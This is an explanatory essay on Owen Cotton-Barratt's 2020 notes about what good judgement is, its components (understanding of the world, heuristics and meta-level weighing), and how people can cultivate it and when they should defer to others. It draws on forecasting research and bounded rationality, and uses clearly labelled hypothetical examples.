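# Owen Cotton-Barratt on good judgement and how to cultivate it

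## What is the 2020 post, and why did its author think judgement mattered so much?

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to look for the most effective ways of doing good. People in the movement use "good judgement" to mean a person's ability to decide well when evidence is thin and there is no settled method. In August 2020, Owen Cotton-Barratt, an EA researcher, published a short set of notes on the subject. He defined good judgement as mental processes that tend to lead to good decisions, and named two main ingredients: understanding of the world, and heuristics, which are rules of thumb about what makes a decision good.

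Cotton-Barratt has a doctorate in mathematics. In 2020 he worked at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where he had founded the Research Scholars Programme, a two-year scheme for early-career researchers. He is now a research consultant, according to *Owen Cotton-Barratt*, a profile on the site of Forethought, which publishes his recent articles.

Longtermism and existential risk are also part of the background to the notes. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, the philosopher William MacAskill distinguished this from "strong longtermism", the view that it is the top priority. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. The philosopher Toby Ord stressed on the same podcast that humanity could not recover from such a catastrophe.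 Cotton-Barratt worked on these risks himself. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), which he wrote with Daniel and Sandberg, sorts extinction risks by how they start doing damage, how they grow to a global scale and how they reach everyone, with a layer of defence at each stage.

### Origin of the post

*"Good judgement" and its components* (Cotton-Barratt, 2020) began as a quick private reply to a question from Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice to people who want to do good. Todd suggested making the reply public, and Cotton-Barratt posted it as his personal thinking on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main discussion site, on 19 August 2020. Five days later he posted it again on LessWrong, a forum devoted to clear reasoning, adding that he expected most of the claims to be fairly uncontroversial.

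Cotton-Barratt wanted a definition because many people interested in EA, himself included, thought that something like good judgement was a key trait for the community but had no common understanding of what it was. Todd had a similar impression. He wrote that people in EA often discussed how to assess, improve and hire for judgement, and did so more than people in most other fields, except possibly some kinds of investing.

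Survey results soon gave this view some support. Todd's *Notes on good judgement and how to develop it*, published by 80,000 Hours in September 2020, included results from that year's survey of the EA Leaders Forum, a gathering of people who run or work at EA organisations. The survey asked which traits respondents would most like to see in new community members over the next five years. Good judgement came first of the ten traits with a score of 5.8, followed by analytical intelligence at 5.1, and an entrepreneurial mindset and independent thinking at 5.0 each. Altruism scored 4.6, honesty scored 4.4, and creativity came last at 3.1.

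The ranking may not be reliable. Todd published the scores without a sample size. In the previous year's survey, 33 of the 56 recipients answered, and one forum commenter estimated that about half of those respondents were in London and 30% in the San Francisco Bay Area, and that few came from organisations working on global poverty. If the 2020 group was similar, the scores reflect the preferences of a few dozen people, many of them longtermists.

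The survey's wording is a bigger problem. One reader asked Todd whether respondents had used the narrow definition printed on the form ("weighing complex information and reaching calibrated conclusions") or the everyday meaning of the word. The reader pointed out that judgement in the everyday sense is useful in nearly every role, whereas creativity or grit matters more in some jobs than in others, so it would be no surprise if judgement came first. Todd replied that he did not know how many people had absorbed the definition, and that his belief in the importance of judgement did not rest on the survey alone. Cotton-Barratt, who was one of the respondents, did not remember paying much attention to the definition in brackets and had answered with something close to his own August notes in mind. The survey is therefore decent evidence that these leaders valued something they called judgement,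 but weak evidence that they all had the same thing in mind.

### Rival definitions

Todd wanted a narrow definition because he thought the standard ones were so broad that judgement was bound to be important. The Cambridge Dictionary, for example, defines it as "the ability to form valuable opinions and make good decisions", which would probably help in any kind of work. Todd defined it instead as "the ability to weigh complex information and reach calibrated conclusions". People are calibrated when their stated confidence matches how often they are right, so four in five of the claims they hold at 80% confidence should prove true.

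Cotton-Barratt found the word "calibrated" puzzling. He told Todd that being well calibrated seemed to him roughly independent of having the right answer more often, and so could not be a large part of what he cared about. For example, if half the questions on a long yes-or-no list will resolve as yes, someone who answers "50%" to every one is perfectly calibrated but tells us nothing about which ones will. He suspected that Todd had more in mind than the wording conveyed. He was probably right, since Todd also described a person of good judgement as someone who focuses on the right questions, combines many pieces of weak evidence using good heuristics, resists common biases and, last on the list, is well calibrated. Todd called Cotton-Barratt's notion "a bit broader" than his own.

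Other people defined good judgement differently. In March 2022 the EA researcher Michael Aird gathered the definitions he knew of in *Collection of definitions of "good judgement"*. Linch, a forum contributor, divided good judgement into forming good enough models of the world under practical constraints, and making good decisions based on those often limited models. The first part is close to Cotton-Barratt's "understanding of the world". The second is broader than his "heuristics", because heuristics are only one means of making decisions. Buck Shlegeris's 2019 description is closer to a list of abilities, including spotting the important questions, noticing how evidence misleads, and knowing when one is out of one's depth and whom to trust.

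These writers mainly disagree about how far judgement is the same as skill at forecasting, which means putting accurate probabilities on future events. Todd thought the two were very closely related, but that forecasting does not cover the choice of questions. Linch thought forecasting bears directly only on the quality of a person's models, and does not capture all of that. A person can have the world's best accuracy score on questions that do not matter. In science and start-ups, being right where others are wrong can matter more than being right about everything they already know. Another commenter argued that if actions are good or bad only through their consequences, then all of judgement except basic values comes down to predicting what one's actions will do. That may be true in principle, but Cotton-Barratt's scheme is about how people with limited time actually decide, and they are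 often guided by rules they follow without working out any prediction.

Both men distinguished good judgement from intelligence. Todd compared intelligence to processing speed and said that very bright people often make foolish decisions. When a reader suggested to Cotton-Barratt that IQ might explain most of good judgement, he agreed that general intelligence helps a great deal, as it does with many complex skills. But he thought it quite possible to be very intelligent and still have poor judgement in his sense, partly because people get so little feedback on their judgement that even clever ones may never have had the chance to train it.

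A more pointed question was whether "good judgement" was a rebranding of rationality as LessWrong understands it. The questioner had noticed that some people in EA disliked LessWrong, which has its own canon of essays and its own vocabulary, and rejected its useful ideas along with the rest. A neutral label might help those ideas spread. Cotton-Barratt answered that he was mildly embarrassed not to have thought about branding at all. He did see an overlap. He used "rationality" to mean both a goal, thinking well, and a culture with a body of material meant to help people reach it. He wanted a name for the goal that took little or no position on the material. He said that plenty of people have much of what he was describing and have never heard of either community, and he wanted to be able to point to what they do well. This is a good reason for a separate term, and it also means that his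 account does not depend on whether LessWrong's methods work.

### The case for judgement

The post says little about why judgement matters. Cotton-Barratt called good decision-making "centrally important for longtermist EA" but said in the same sentence that he would not go into the reasons. Near the end he described what he hoped for from people who are good at weighing different perspectives, including fewer badly damaging mistakes, but good judgement has that benefit in any field. The case for longtermists in particular has to come from what he and Todd wrote or said elsewhere over the following months.

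Todd made the fullest argument. He observed that most fields have ways of getting by on modest judgement. Company founders can get feedback by trying things and seeing what brings in revenue. Engineers have proven quantitative rules, anthropologists have standard research methods, and other people can rely on traditions built on centuries of practical experience. Someone who wants to do as much good as possible has less of this to rely on. Even in global health, where data are relatively plentiful, researchers have argued at length over whether treating children for parasitic worms is cost-effective. Existential risk is far harder to study because an existential catastrophe can happen only once, which limits how much anyone can learn from data about preventing it, though Todd noted in a footnote that one can still count wars and smaller disasters, which are risk factors. The field is also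 new and has no established heuristics for beginners. People working in it therefore have to rely on judgement, at the very least to choose whose judgement to follow.

Cotton-Barratt accepted Todd's argument about feedback within weeks of declining to give an argument himself. Replying to the reader who thought judgement useful everywhere, he agreed that in the broad sense it is, but said it matters more where feedback is poor, for the reasons Todd had given. He added that the cluster of abilities Todd was describing is disproportionately important for thinking about strategic directions.

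Poor feedback explains why longtermists need good judgement, but it is equally a reason to expect that few of them have it, as Cotton-Barratt's own remark about intelligence implies. It also makes the people who do have it hard to identify, since nobody can check their record on the questions that matter most. Todd cited research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock showing that many experts do not have particularly accurate judgement even about events whose outcomes become known. He also noted that a plan with a good fallback requires less judgement, because the fallback limits the damage when one's judgement is wrong. The argument from poor feedback therefore supports trying to cultivate judgement much more than it supports trusting the judgement of whoever happens to be in charge.

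Todd also argued that people with trusted judgement were scarce. Such people can set an organisation's strategy or make large grants, and he thought the community was especially short of them at a time when it had more money than it could easily spend. Cotton-Barratt (2020) said something similar in *AMA*, a public question-and-answer session that ran from late August into September 2020. Aird had described a common complaint that EA had many promising but inexperienced researchers and too few people to mentor them. Cotton-Barratt mostly agreed but thought "researchers" was the wrong category. He thought the shortage was of people who are decent at working out what to do "amongst-the-innumerable-possibilities", and that research was only one of the things they could do. Aird asked whether he meant choosing strategies and interventions rather than making organisations' small day-to-day decisions.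 Cotton-Barratt said he mostly did, but he saw a grey area, because people who are good at this stay in touch with the reasons behind a choice, and those reasons affect how they carry it out.

He did not use the phrase "good judgement" in that answer, so linking it to the notes from two weeks earlier requires a small inference. The inference seems safe, because he wrote in the same thread that much of his research had been about how individuals and groups can make good decisions under deep uncertainty.

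Cotton-Barratt's concern with groups gives his case for good judgement its largest scale. In December 2020 he gave a podcast interview, which the hosts introduced with the idea of an epistemic system, meaning a process for directing attention, generating ideas and judging which of them are good. Academia and the press are examples, and society as a whole can be seen as a huge system made up of many smaller ones. The hosts said that how these systems absorb and combine information more or less determines the direction of the future. If so, better judgement is valuable far beyond the decisions of the person who has it. But the step from there to improving individuals' judgement still needs an argument, because poor incentives or structure can make a system go wrong even when its members reason well.

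In late 2020 and early 2021, Cotton-Barratt wrote a series of posts, *Everyday Longtermism*, on how longtermist ideas might guide action at many different scales. Discussing the title post with readers, he said he was assuming only that an action's indirect effects over fifty years or more matter more in expectation than the effects one can directly observe. He considered this a fairly modest assumption, which did not require an astronomically large future. If it is right, longtermists have little feedback on nearly everything they do, not just their work on extinction risk, because the results that matter most arrive too late to learn from.

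### Good judgement and bad goals

Aird raised the most serious difficulty in the comments under the original post. He thought helping people in EA and related communities develop good judgement would be quite valuable, but warned that people could sometimes use it to pursue counterproductive goals. Elsewhere he had argued that making someone more intelligent without making them more benevolent can do harm if their benevolence is below some threshold, partly because they become better at carrying out a harmful plan.

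A commenter on LessWrong approached the same point through the definition, suggesting that someone with good judgement tends to choose things other people will be glad of, while someone who makes good decisions may only be choosing what suits themselves. Cotton-Barratt regarded judgement and decision-making as pretty much the same thing, so he placed the distinction in the word "good" instead. He had mostly meant something like "globally good", which includes the values the commenter had in mind, but he accepted that one could also speak of "prudentially good" judgement, which leaves them out.

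On this reading, a brilliant strategist with terrible aims does not have good judgement, so Aird's case cannot arise. But the reply only settles what the term means, and the practical worry remains. People cannot teach "globally good judgement" as a single thing, only teach and practise skills such as building models and making forecasts, which can help a harmful project as well as a kind one.

Cotton-Barratt seems to have shared Aird's concern. According to Aird, he observed in *Everyday longtermism* that a person who becomes more strategic without becoming more virtuous could do substantially more harm, because strategic people move into areas where their actions have larger effects. This makes character part of the case for judgement. It is also in some tension with the Leaders Forum survey, where altruism scored 1.2 points lower than judgement, though respondents may have assumed that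 anyone joining an altruistic movement would already be altruistic.

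## What are the components of good judgement, and how do they work together?

*"Good judgement" and its components* describes two main ingredients of good judgement, understanding of the world and heuristics. A manager hiring a programmer can use understanding of the world to predict how well each candidate would do the job. The manager can instead follow a heuristic, such as Cotton-Barratt's example of giving coding tests a lot of weight. The piece also describes meta-level judgement, the ability to decide how much weight to give different perspectives.

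### Understanding and heuristics

Understanding of the world helps people predict how things are now, where they are heading and what difference an action would make. Cotton-Barratt included several sub-skills in this, such as building models (simplified accounts of how the parts of a situation affect one another), making calibrated estimates and knowing the relevant facts. Some understanding is implicit. An experienced manager may expect a candidate to struggle without being able to say why, and this still counts as understanding because it is a prediction. Understanding also varies a lot by domain. Someone who knows a great deal about vaccines may know very little about elections, but could apply some of the same skill at model-building and estimation to both.

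Heuristics come without a full causal explanation of why they work. Someone who turns down a dubious deal may not know who would have found out or what the consequences would have been. Some heuristics are general, such as "avoid doing sketchy things", while others are narrow, such as a rule about coding tests that applies only to hiring programmers. People usually hold them implicitly.

Cotton-Barratt thought that good judgement generally needs a blend of heuristics and models. People who rely only on heuristics have trouble thinking through situations unlike any they have faced, which is a problem for anyone working on existential risk. People who rely only on models are limited by what they can calculate. *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), an essay by the charity evaluator GiveWell on how it compares very different causes, contains a good example of the second problem. The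 economist Robin Hanson argued for cryonics (having one's body frozen in the hope of later revival) with a chain of ten propositions, each of which he thought 50–80% likely. If the right figure for just one of them is 1 in 100,000, his answer is badly wrong however carefully he estimated the other nine.

Calculation also takes time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* quotes the statistician Leonard Savage on a person who has to bet on a remote digit of pi. To comply fully with the standard theory of rational choice, this person would have to compute the digit, even if that cost more than the prize. Herbert Simon introduced the term "bounded rationality" in the 1950s for the rational behaviour possible with limited information and computing power.

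*Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* (Thorstad, 2022) points out that simple heuristics reliably outperform complex rules in some settings. But a sensible rule can still produce a poor choice. In Thorstad's example, a traveller decides to book the first hotel room they find that costs less than $150, has three stars and breakfast, and is within five miles of a conference. They may miss an excellent $100 room six miles away and end up in a barely satisfactory one at the top of their price range. The rule may still be worth having, because it saves a long search. Cotton-Barratt's definition allows for occasional poor choices, since good judgement only has to *tend* towards good decisions.

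### Weighing the perspectives

Cotton-Barratt illustrated meta-level judgement with an advert. Someone thinks it will make a good impression and bring users to their product, but it contains a minor inaccuracy that would take much more awkward wording to avoid. He listed six perspectives on whether to publish, and thought each had something legitimate to contribute. He gave no numbers, so the scores in this table are hypothetical. They run from −1 (strongly against publishing) to +1 (strongly in favour).

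| Perspective | Type | Hypothetical score |
|---|---|---|
| "Don't lie" | Heuristic | −1.0 |
| "Have snappy adverts" | Heuristic | +0.6 |
| Gut prediction of what will happen | Implicit model | +0.3 |
| Spreadsheet of what will happen | Explicit model | +0.5 |
| Partner's advice | Another person's view | −0.2 |
| Professional marketer's advice | Another person's view | +0.4 |

With equal weights, the average is +0.10, which narrowly favours publishing. If honesty gets twice the weight of each other perspective, the average falls to about −0.06 and the advert should not run. The decision flips once honesty has more than 1.6 times the weight of the others, even though the facts and the advice stay the same, so two sensible people could easily reach opposite decisions.

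Now suppose the spreadsheet only restates the marketer's advice in numbers. Counting both would count the same advice twice. Dropping the marketer's separate score cuts the equal-weight average to +0.04, and giving honesty only 1.2 times the weight of the others is then enough to reverse the result. Anyone choosing weights therefore has to notice when two perspectives come from the same source.

The limits of the scale matter too. If the spreadsheet predicted a huge number of new users and scored +10, the average would rise to about +1.7, and doubling the weight on honesty would not change the decision. GiveWell tries to prevent this through "cluster thinking", which means weighing the conclusions of several perspectives and limiting the influence of uncertain ones. A shaky argument that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising a cause as global poverty gets no more weight than a shaky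 argument that it is ten times as promising. In "sequence thinking", everything goes into one model, and a single large number can determine the conclusion. GiveWell's essay recommends cluster thinking for choosing between actions and sequence thinking for generating ideas and exposing assumptions.

Cotton-Barratt set no such limit on the weights, and said that people sometimes let one perspective dominate. This need not conflict with GiveWell's approach, which limits the weight only of uncertain perspectives. A person who treats "don't lie" as a firm rule will not publish the advert, whatever the other five scores are. An average cannot represent such a rule, so averaging the scores suits only some decisions.

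Research on forecasting gives a reason not to worry too much about exact weights. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) discusses the puzzle, which Stock and Watson named in 2004, of why simple ways of combining forecasts repeatedly outperform sophisticated ones in practice. Weights that are optimal in theory perform poorly, probably in part because people have to estimate them from limited data. But these studies combine numerical forecasts of the same quantity, so they give no reason to think that "don't lie" and "have snappy adverts" deserve equal weight.

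Cotton-Barratt did not expect people to do sums like these. He thought that the weights are generally implicit, and that they may reflect both understanding ("marketers should know about this stuff") and experience of whose advice has been good in the past. When discussing theories of change (accounts of how an organisation's work is supposed to lead to results) in his question-and-answer session, he warned that the best explicit statement of an idea can be "dumber than your real internal sense of it", and that it may then be better to follow the internal sense. He admitted that he might lean too far this way, and said he had appreciated it when people pushed him to state his best guesses. In the advert example, writing down the scores helps people notice the marketer's double vote, which is otherwise easy to miss.

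### Why the weighing ends in a heuristic

Cotton-Barratt argued that the choice of weights is almost always a heuristic itself. The person with the advert could build a model of how far to trust the marketer, perhaps from the results of earlier campaigns. But they would then have to decide how far to trust that model, and if they built a second model to decide that, they would face the same question about the second one. People with limited time have to "get off the understanding train" at some point, as he put it. They use shortcuts to decide when to think for longer, when to wrap up and when to build an explicit model.

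Philosophers call this a regress problem. Thorstad explains it with the example of deciding how much to save for retirement. Because deliberation takes effort, a fuller description of the problem includes choosing a method for deciding how much to save. An even fuller one includes choosing how to pick that method. The effort needed to solve the problem rises rapidly with each level, while the benefits of the added complexity soon diminish.

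Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015) express the same point in algebra in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*. Let U(π) be the value of a policy π, and C(π) the resources used to evaluate it. An agent who accounts for these resources will try to maximise U(π) − C(π) instead of U(π). But if U′(π) is that difference, finding the policy that maximises it also uses resources, C′(π). Subtracting C′(π) creates another problem, which takes further resources to solve. Each higher-level problem is also typically harder than the one below it. Ortega and colleagues conclude that agents cannot fully account for the resources their own thinking uses, although they can still usefully reason about them. They propose modelling an agent as someone who may run out of resources at any moment and must then act on the best answer found so far. *Defeasible Decisions* (2013) offers a simpler solution, which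 is to accept a less than optimal choice at the highest level.

These arguments support Cotton-Barratt's claim that explicit justification has to stop somewhere, but they don't show how soon. Recording how often a marketer was right is practical for a company that runs hundreds of adverts, but probably not for someone who will only ever run one.

Cotton-Barratt later used the idea of bounded rationality to answer a reader who asked whether ambiguity aversion, the tendency to avoid options whose odds are unknown, is irrational. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, describe the classic example, which comes from Daniel Ellsberg. An urn contains 40 black balls and 80 that are red or yellow in an unknown ratio. Many people would rather bet on black than on red. But if the choice is between "red or yellow" and "black or yellow", the same people pick "red or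 yellow", because they know that 80 balls will win. No set of probabilities fits both choices. The first implies that black is more likely than red, and the second implies the opposite, since yellow wins either way.

Cotton-Barratt answered that a fully rational agent would not be averse to ambiguity, and would commit to a single set of probabilities. For bounded agents, he called the aversion "a (very) useful heuristic", particularly where other people may have designed the situation and stand to gain from the agent's loss. He also thought it could make sense for bounded agents to work with a range of probabilities. If they put the chance of an event at 10–20%, and a precaution is worth taking at anything above 5%, they can decide without a more precise estimate. If the precaution were worth taking only above 15%, they would have to consider whether a better estimate is worth the effort.

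He went on to criticise the assumption that bounded agents should copy fully rational ones whenever they can work out what those would do. Matching the ideal in one respect can take an agent further from it overall. His example was a theorem that, with perfect information and rational taxpayers, the top marginal rate in an optimal tax system is zero. An official might have giant spreadsheets of every taxpayer's preferences but be unable to carry out the full calculation. The official would know that the best system has a zero rate somewhere at the top, but not where. They would probably choose a system without one, even though they knew this was not optimal.

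Cotton-Barratt said that he had previously thought ambiguity aversion irrational, and did not know whether anyone had published his new view. Al-Najjar and Weinstein had argued for a similar view. They think it wise to be wary of unknown odds when buying a used car or betting on a horse, because the other side may know more or be able to change the odds. They argue that people misapply this heuristic in laboratory experiments, where nobody is manipulating the odds. They cite an experiment by Yoram Halevy that tested whether people could combine the probabilities in a lottery with more than one stage. Of those who could, 96% were indifferent to ambiguity, and of those who could not, 95% were averse to it.

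Al-Najjar and Weinstein are stricter than Cotton-Barratt, because they call the aversion a mistake whenever nobody can manipulate the odds. The two positions are compatible if a heuristic can be worth having and still give the wrong answer in a particular case, as with the hotel room. Halevy's result also suggests one way understanding and heuristics can work together. People who understand probability better may be able to tell when the usual caution does not apply.

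### Does "heuristic" cover too much?

In the comments on *"Good judgement" and its components*, a reader called ofer argued that people usually need to understand why a heuristic is good and what following it will lead to. He or she reasoned that people never see what would have happened if they had ignored the heuristic, and that its indirect effects may outweigh the visible ones. Cotton-Barratt agreed with much of this, and said that failing to find even a plausible explanation after looking for one can be significant evidence against a heuristic. But he thought that people use too many small, implicit heuristics to understand most of them, and that they can justifiably trust some explicit ones without fully understanding them. For example, he only partly understood why it is good to avoid sketchy things, and could not fully define "sketchy", but he had seen and heard of enough cases to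 find the rule useful.

Ofer then explained that the objection was about explicit heuristics. Cotton-Barratt replied that the line between implicit and explicit is not always clear, but agreed that anyone adopting an explicit heuristic from elsewhere should usually understand how it works, unless they trust its source enough. That left little disagreement about everyday decisions. Ofer's point about indirect effects is harder to answer, because experience of avoiding sketchy things mostly teaches people about the consequences they can see, and longtermists care most about the ones they can't.

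A commenter on LessWrong thought the scheme left out self-control, meaning the ability to act on good judgement when it conflicts with short-term drives. For example, a person may know they should wait until morning to reply to an angry email, but reply anyway. Cotton-Barratt classed this under meta-level judgement, as a matter of which heuristics people use when their understanding and impulses clash. He also suggested describing self-control as a strategy for acting according to one's better judgement. The second description seems more accurate and is closer to the commenter's view, because the person with the email has already judged correctly that they should wait but lacks the ability to do it.

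By this stage, "heuristic" covers rules about honesty, how much weight to give other people's advice, when to stop thinking and how to handle impulses. If every step in a decision that doesn't come from a model counts as a heuristic, the claim that people choose their weights by heuristic is nearly true by definition, and no experiment could refute it. Cotton-Barratt presented the scheme as a personal way of dividing up the subject that he had found useful, so it may be fairer to ask whether it helps people notice what they are doing. Individual heuristics are much easier to test. For example, an employer can check whether programmers who did well on the coding test later did well in the job.

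### What meta-level judgement adds

Cotton-Barratt hoped that people would develop good object-level judgement, meaning judgement about a particular domain. He thought strategic questions were especially tricky and important, and also mentioned technical domains such as AI and procedural ones such as running organisations. Few people will have good judgement in all of these domains, so decision-makers often depend on others. He wrote that good meta-level judgement can act as a "force-multiplier" on the best object-level judgement available to them.

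He did not argue for this claim in the notes, but a hypothetical example makes it plausible. Suppose three advisers answer yes-or-no questions correctly 60%, 70% and 85% of the time. A decision-maker who chooses between them at random will be right about 72% of the time. One who recognises the best adviser will be right 85% of the time, without knowing any more about the subject. If a fourth adviser joins who is right 95% of the time, the first decision-maker gains about 6 percentage points and the second gains 10, so good advice is more useful to people who can recognise it. If all the advisers were equally good, recognising the best would add nothing.

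A decision-maker who cannot tell which of the original three advisers is best could follow the majority. If the advisers make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right about 81% of the time. Picking a single adviser is better only if the decision-maker can identify the best one at least four times in five. With reliable track records, it makes sense to follow the 85% adviser even when the other two disagree. Longtermists seldom have such records, so they will often do better by combining views.

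Cotton-Barratt also claimed that good meta-level judgement makes badly damaging mistakes "quite a lot less likely". Suppose the same three advisers review a plan that would end in disaster. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss the danger is only 1.8%. But a decision-maker who dropped every plan that any adviser opposed would also reject about 64% of good plans, so they still have to judge which lone warnings to take seriously. And if the advisers all rely on the same source, as the spreadsheet and the marketer did, they may all miss the danger together.

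## How can judgement be cultivated, and is there evidence that the advice works?

Cotton-Barratt gave separate advice for the two main ingredients of good judgement, understanding of the world and heuristics. People can improve their understanding largely through study and practice. To improve their heuristics, they need experience of making decisions and, ideally, the company of people who already make them well. Experiments support some of the advice on understanding, but there is much less evidence for the advice on heuristics.

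### Improving understanding and heuristics

To build understanding, Cotton-Barratt recommended learning foundational facts about important domains and practising skills such as model-building and forecasting. People can also borrow models from others, although they may not know how far to trust them. In *"Good judgement" and its components* he pointed out that a borrowed model can be useful even to someone who doesn't trust it, because it gives clues about where to look. For example, someone who doubts an economist's model predicting that a new tax will cut smoking can still learn from it that they need to find out how smokers respond to prices.

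When a reader at Cotton-Barratt's 2020 question-and-answer session asked how to prepare for mentoring researchers, he suggested a more specific exercise. He advised reading a lot of research and forming views about which pieces are valuable, then trying to identify flaws in the good ones and merits in the bad ones. This seems just as useful for people who don't plan to mentor anyone.

People can improve their heuristics by noticing what worked well or badly for them. Cotton-Barratt advised treating any new rule drawn from this experience as a hypothesis. For example, a manager who regrets hiring a charming candidate might suspect that charm counts for too much in interviews, and check this against the next few hires.

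He also recommended spending time with people who have good judgement, partly to see their heuristics in action. He thought it especially useful to ask them about decisions that were surprising or didn't quite make sense. Their feedback on one's own decisions can also help a lot, if they know enough about the circumstances.

Cotton-Barratt thought heuristics were difficult to learn from writing, because it is hard to convey when a rule applies and how much weight to give it. Someone who has memorised "avoid doing sketchy things" may still not know which deals are sketchy. If they see a colleague turn down one awkward deal and accept another, they can ask what made the difference.

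He left open a problem with passing on heuristics. Sharing them makes learning much more efficient, since nobody has time to rediscover them all. But if people pass on rules without grounding them in their own experience, or in cases they have heard about directly, the rules can spread after they have stopped being useful. For instance, a company might keep giving coding tests a lot of weight long after its programmers' main job has become talking to customers.

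In the comments, Cotton-Barratt suggested partly solving this by treating someone else's explicit rule as a hypothesis, seeing how it performs in different contexts, and only then deciding how much weight to give it. This works best for decisions that people make often. Suppose half of all decisions of some kind turn out well, and a rule raises this to 70%. A person would need to see about 50 outcomes to have a four-in-five chance of distinguishing the improvement from luck. Within a few years, a manager at a large company might see how that many hires turn out, but someone choosing strategies for preventing extinction could work for a whole career without seeing one clear outcome.

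### Evidence on training, feedback and incentives

The best evidence on improving judgement comes from forecasting. According to Todd's notes for 80,000 Hours, Philip Tetlock measured how accurately people predicted current affairs, studied the habits of the best forecasters, and used what he learned to create a training programme. His Good Judgment Project then tested the programme in randomised trials. Most techniques for improving decisions have never been rigorously tested. The training improved accuracy by around 10%, and the effect lasted several years. In the version Chang and colleagues reported in 2016, one hour of training in probabilistic reasoning produced a noticeable improvement.

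Researchers usually measure this kind of accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a 70% chance scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if it happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Answering 50% to every question always scores 0.25. A well-calibrated forecaster who is 72% confident in every answer can expect a score of about 0.20. Cutting that by 10%, to about 0.18, is equivalent to becoming 76% confident while staying well calibrated, which is a modest improvement but a good one for an hour's work.

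These trials are relevant to understanding of the world, which Cotton-Barratt takes to include making calibrated estimates. They may also help explain why he recommended learning facts as well as practising skills. Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed the research for the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, found it plausible that calibration training mainly improves calibration, while knowledge of a subject improves "resolution", the ability to tell events that will happen from events that won't.

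It is much less clear that the training would help with existential risk. Tetlock's first piece of advice is not to waste time on questions where even elaborate models do no better than chance. Some questions about the long-run future may be like this, and longtermists can't ignore all of them. Tetlock also thinks that making forecasts is not enough without scoring them, and nobody can score a forecast about 2100 this decade. Todd still thought that people who improve at forecasting are likely to improve their general judgement, but this was his own estimate, and the trials did not test it.

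Research on expert intuition is more relevant to heuristics, because people usually hold them implicitly. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein argued in 2009 that an expert's intuition is trustworthy only if the expert's environment is regular enough to have learnable patterns and the expert has had good feedback from which to learn them. Chess meets both conditions. Hiring partly meets them, since a manager soon finds out how new employees perform but rarely learns how the rejected candidates would have done. Existential-risk strategy offers few repeated situations and very little feedback.

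This is a problem for the advice to learn from people with good judgement, because in such a field neither they nor their students can easily check whether their heuristics work. Todd expected learning this way to be the best method, though he had not seen any research on it. Many people he knew had told him that debating difficult questions with people of good judgement helped them most. Their reports are some evidence, but people who enjoy a debate may well overestimate how much they learned from it.

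Poor feedback was also part of Cotton-Barratt's answer to Ozzie Gooen, the reader who thought intelligence might explain most of good judgement. Gooen, one of the first people to complete Cotton-Barratt's Research Scholars Programme, had the impression that people with good judgement were much like those whom hedge funds want as analysts, or who make strong executives. Hedge fund analysts, though, get feedback fairly quickly on whether they were right. According to Todd's notes, the psychologist Keith Stanovich's concept of rationality, roughly the ability to avoid cognitive biases, has a correlation of about 0.7 with intelligence. Squaring this gives 0.49, so intelligence accounts for about half of the variation in rationality between people, which leaves plenty for other factors.

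Another commenter, MaxRa, observed that people seem to develop good judgement automatically where they get feedback and have a personal stake in the result, such as when choosing a meal or deciding whom to talk to about a personal problem. MaxRa wondered whether people could recreate these incentives by having peers look at their reasoning, betting on their beliefs and making their track records public. Muehlhauser's review lends this some support, as some studies suggest that money or peer approval can improve accuracy if the incentive is strong enough. In many fields, though, people have stronger incentives to appear confident, be entertaining or show loyalty to a group. Public track records could also have a drawback for longtermists, because they reward work on questions that are resolved soon.

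### When to rely on other people's judgement

People who can't test their own judgement may want to rely on someone else's. In *Deferring* (2022), Cotton-Barratt defined deferring as adopting another's view over one's own independent view, or instead of taking the time to form one. He distinguished epistemic deferring, which people do because they think someone else knows better, from deferring to authority, which they do because of a formal or social expectation. A visitor who asks a friend where to find good coffee is deferring epistemically. Someone who helps a friend cook and cuts the carrots as the friend wants, despite preferring another way, is deferring to authority.

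Epistemic deferring lets people benefit from knowledge they don't have. Cotton-Barratt argued that for most questions there is someone whose judgement would be better than ours if they had the facts we have. If we want accuracy above all, and are willing to work to find that better judgement, we should defer. Often these conditions hold only partly, and then partial deferring may be right. A person choosing between two jobs might let their friends' strong preference settle a close decision, but not override a clear preference of their own.

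Deferring to authority lets people coordinate. People on a large software project will never all agree about its design, but they can work together if someone has the authority to decide. Cotton-Barratt thought people in EA were too reluctant to ask for this kind of deference. They may instead put social pressure on colleagues to share their beliefs, which he considered worse for coordination and more damaging to people's thinking. He wanted more people to be happy to take jobs on projects they did not fully believe in, while remaining free to hold and express their own opinions.

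For someone trying to develop judgement, the main drawback of deferring to others is that it slows learning. People who act on their own models soon discover some of the mistakes in them, while people who follow instructions test their own views less. Deferring can still be good for beginners, and for people who have ignored something because they wrongly think it unimportant. Cotton-Barratt advised beginners to "defer-but-question", which means assuming that what they are told is correct but being intensely curious about why.

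He described other ways deferring can go wrong. People may choose the wrong expert, or the expert may not know enough about their situation. The second problem is worst when people guess what someone would advise from an article they wrote, which is similar to the difficulty of learning heuristics from writing. People can also forget that they borrowed a belief, and so fail to reconsider it once they know more. Employees may start to believe their boss's plan when they only needed to follow it. When many members of a group defer to one another, it is hard to tell how many reached a view independently.

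Cotton-Barratt recommended epistemic deferring in the early stages of learning an established subject. He also recommended it when a good answer matters enough to justify the effort of deciding whom to trust and there is a further reason to defer, such as that the person doesn't want to master the topic, would learn little from the experience, or intends to defer only slightly. People can also ask for advice without deferring. Whether to defer to an authority often depends on whether one wants to be part of the arrangement. He wanted people to be open about both kinds of deferring, for example by telling a boss that they are following the plan but that another looks better to them. He thought people in authority should make it clear whether they expect deference, and that they have much of the responsibility for encouraging others to think independently.

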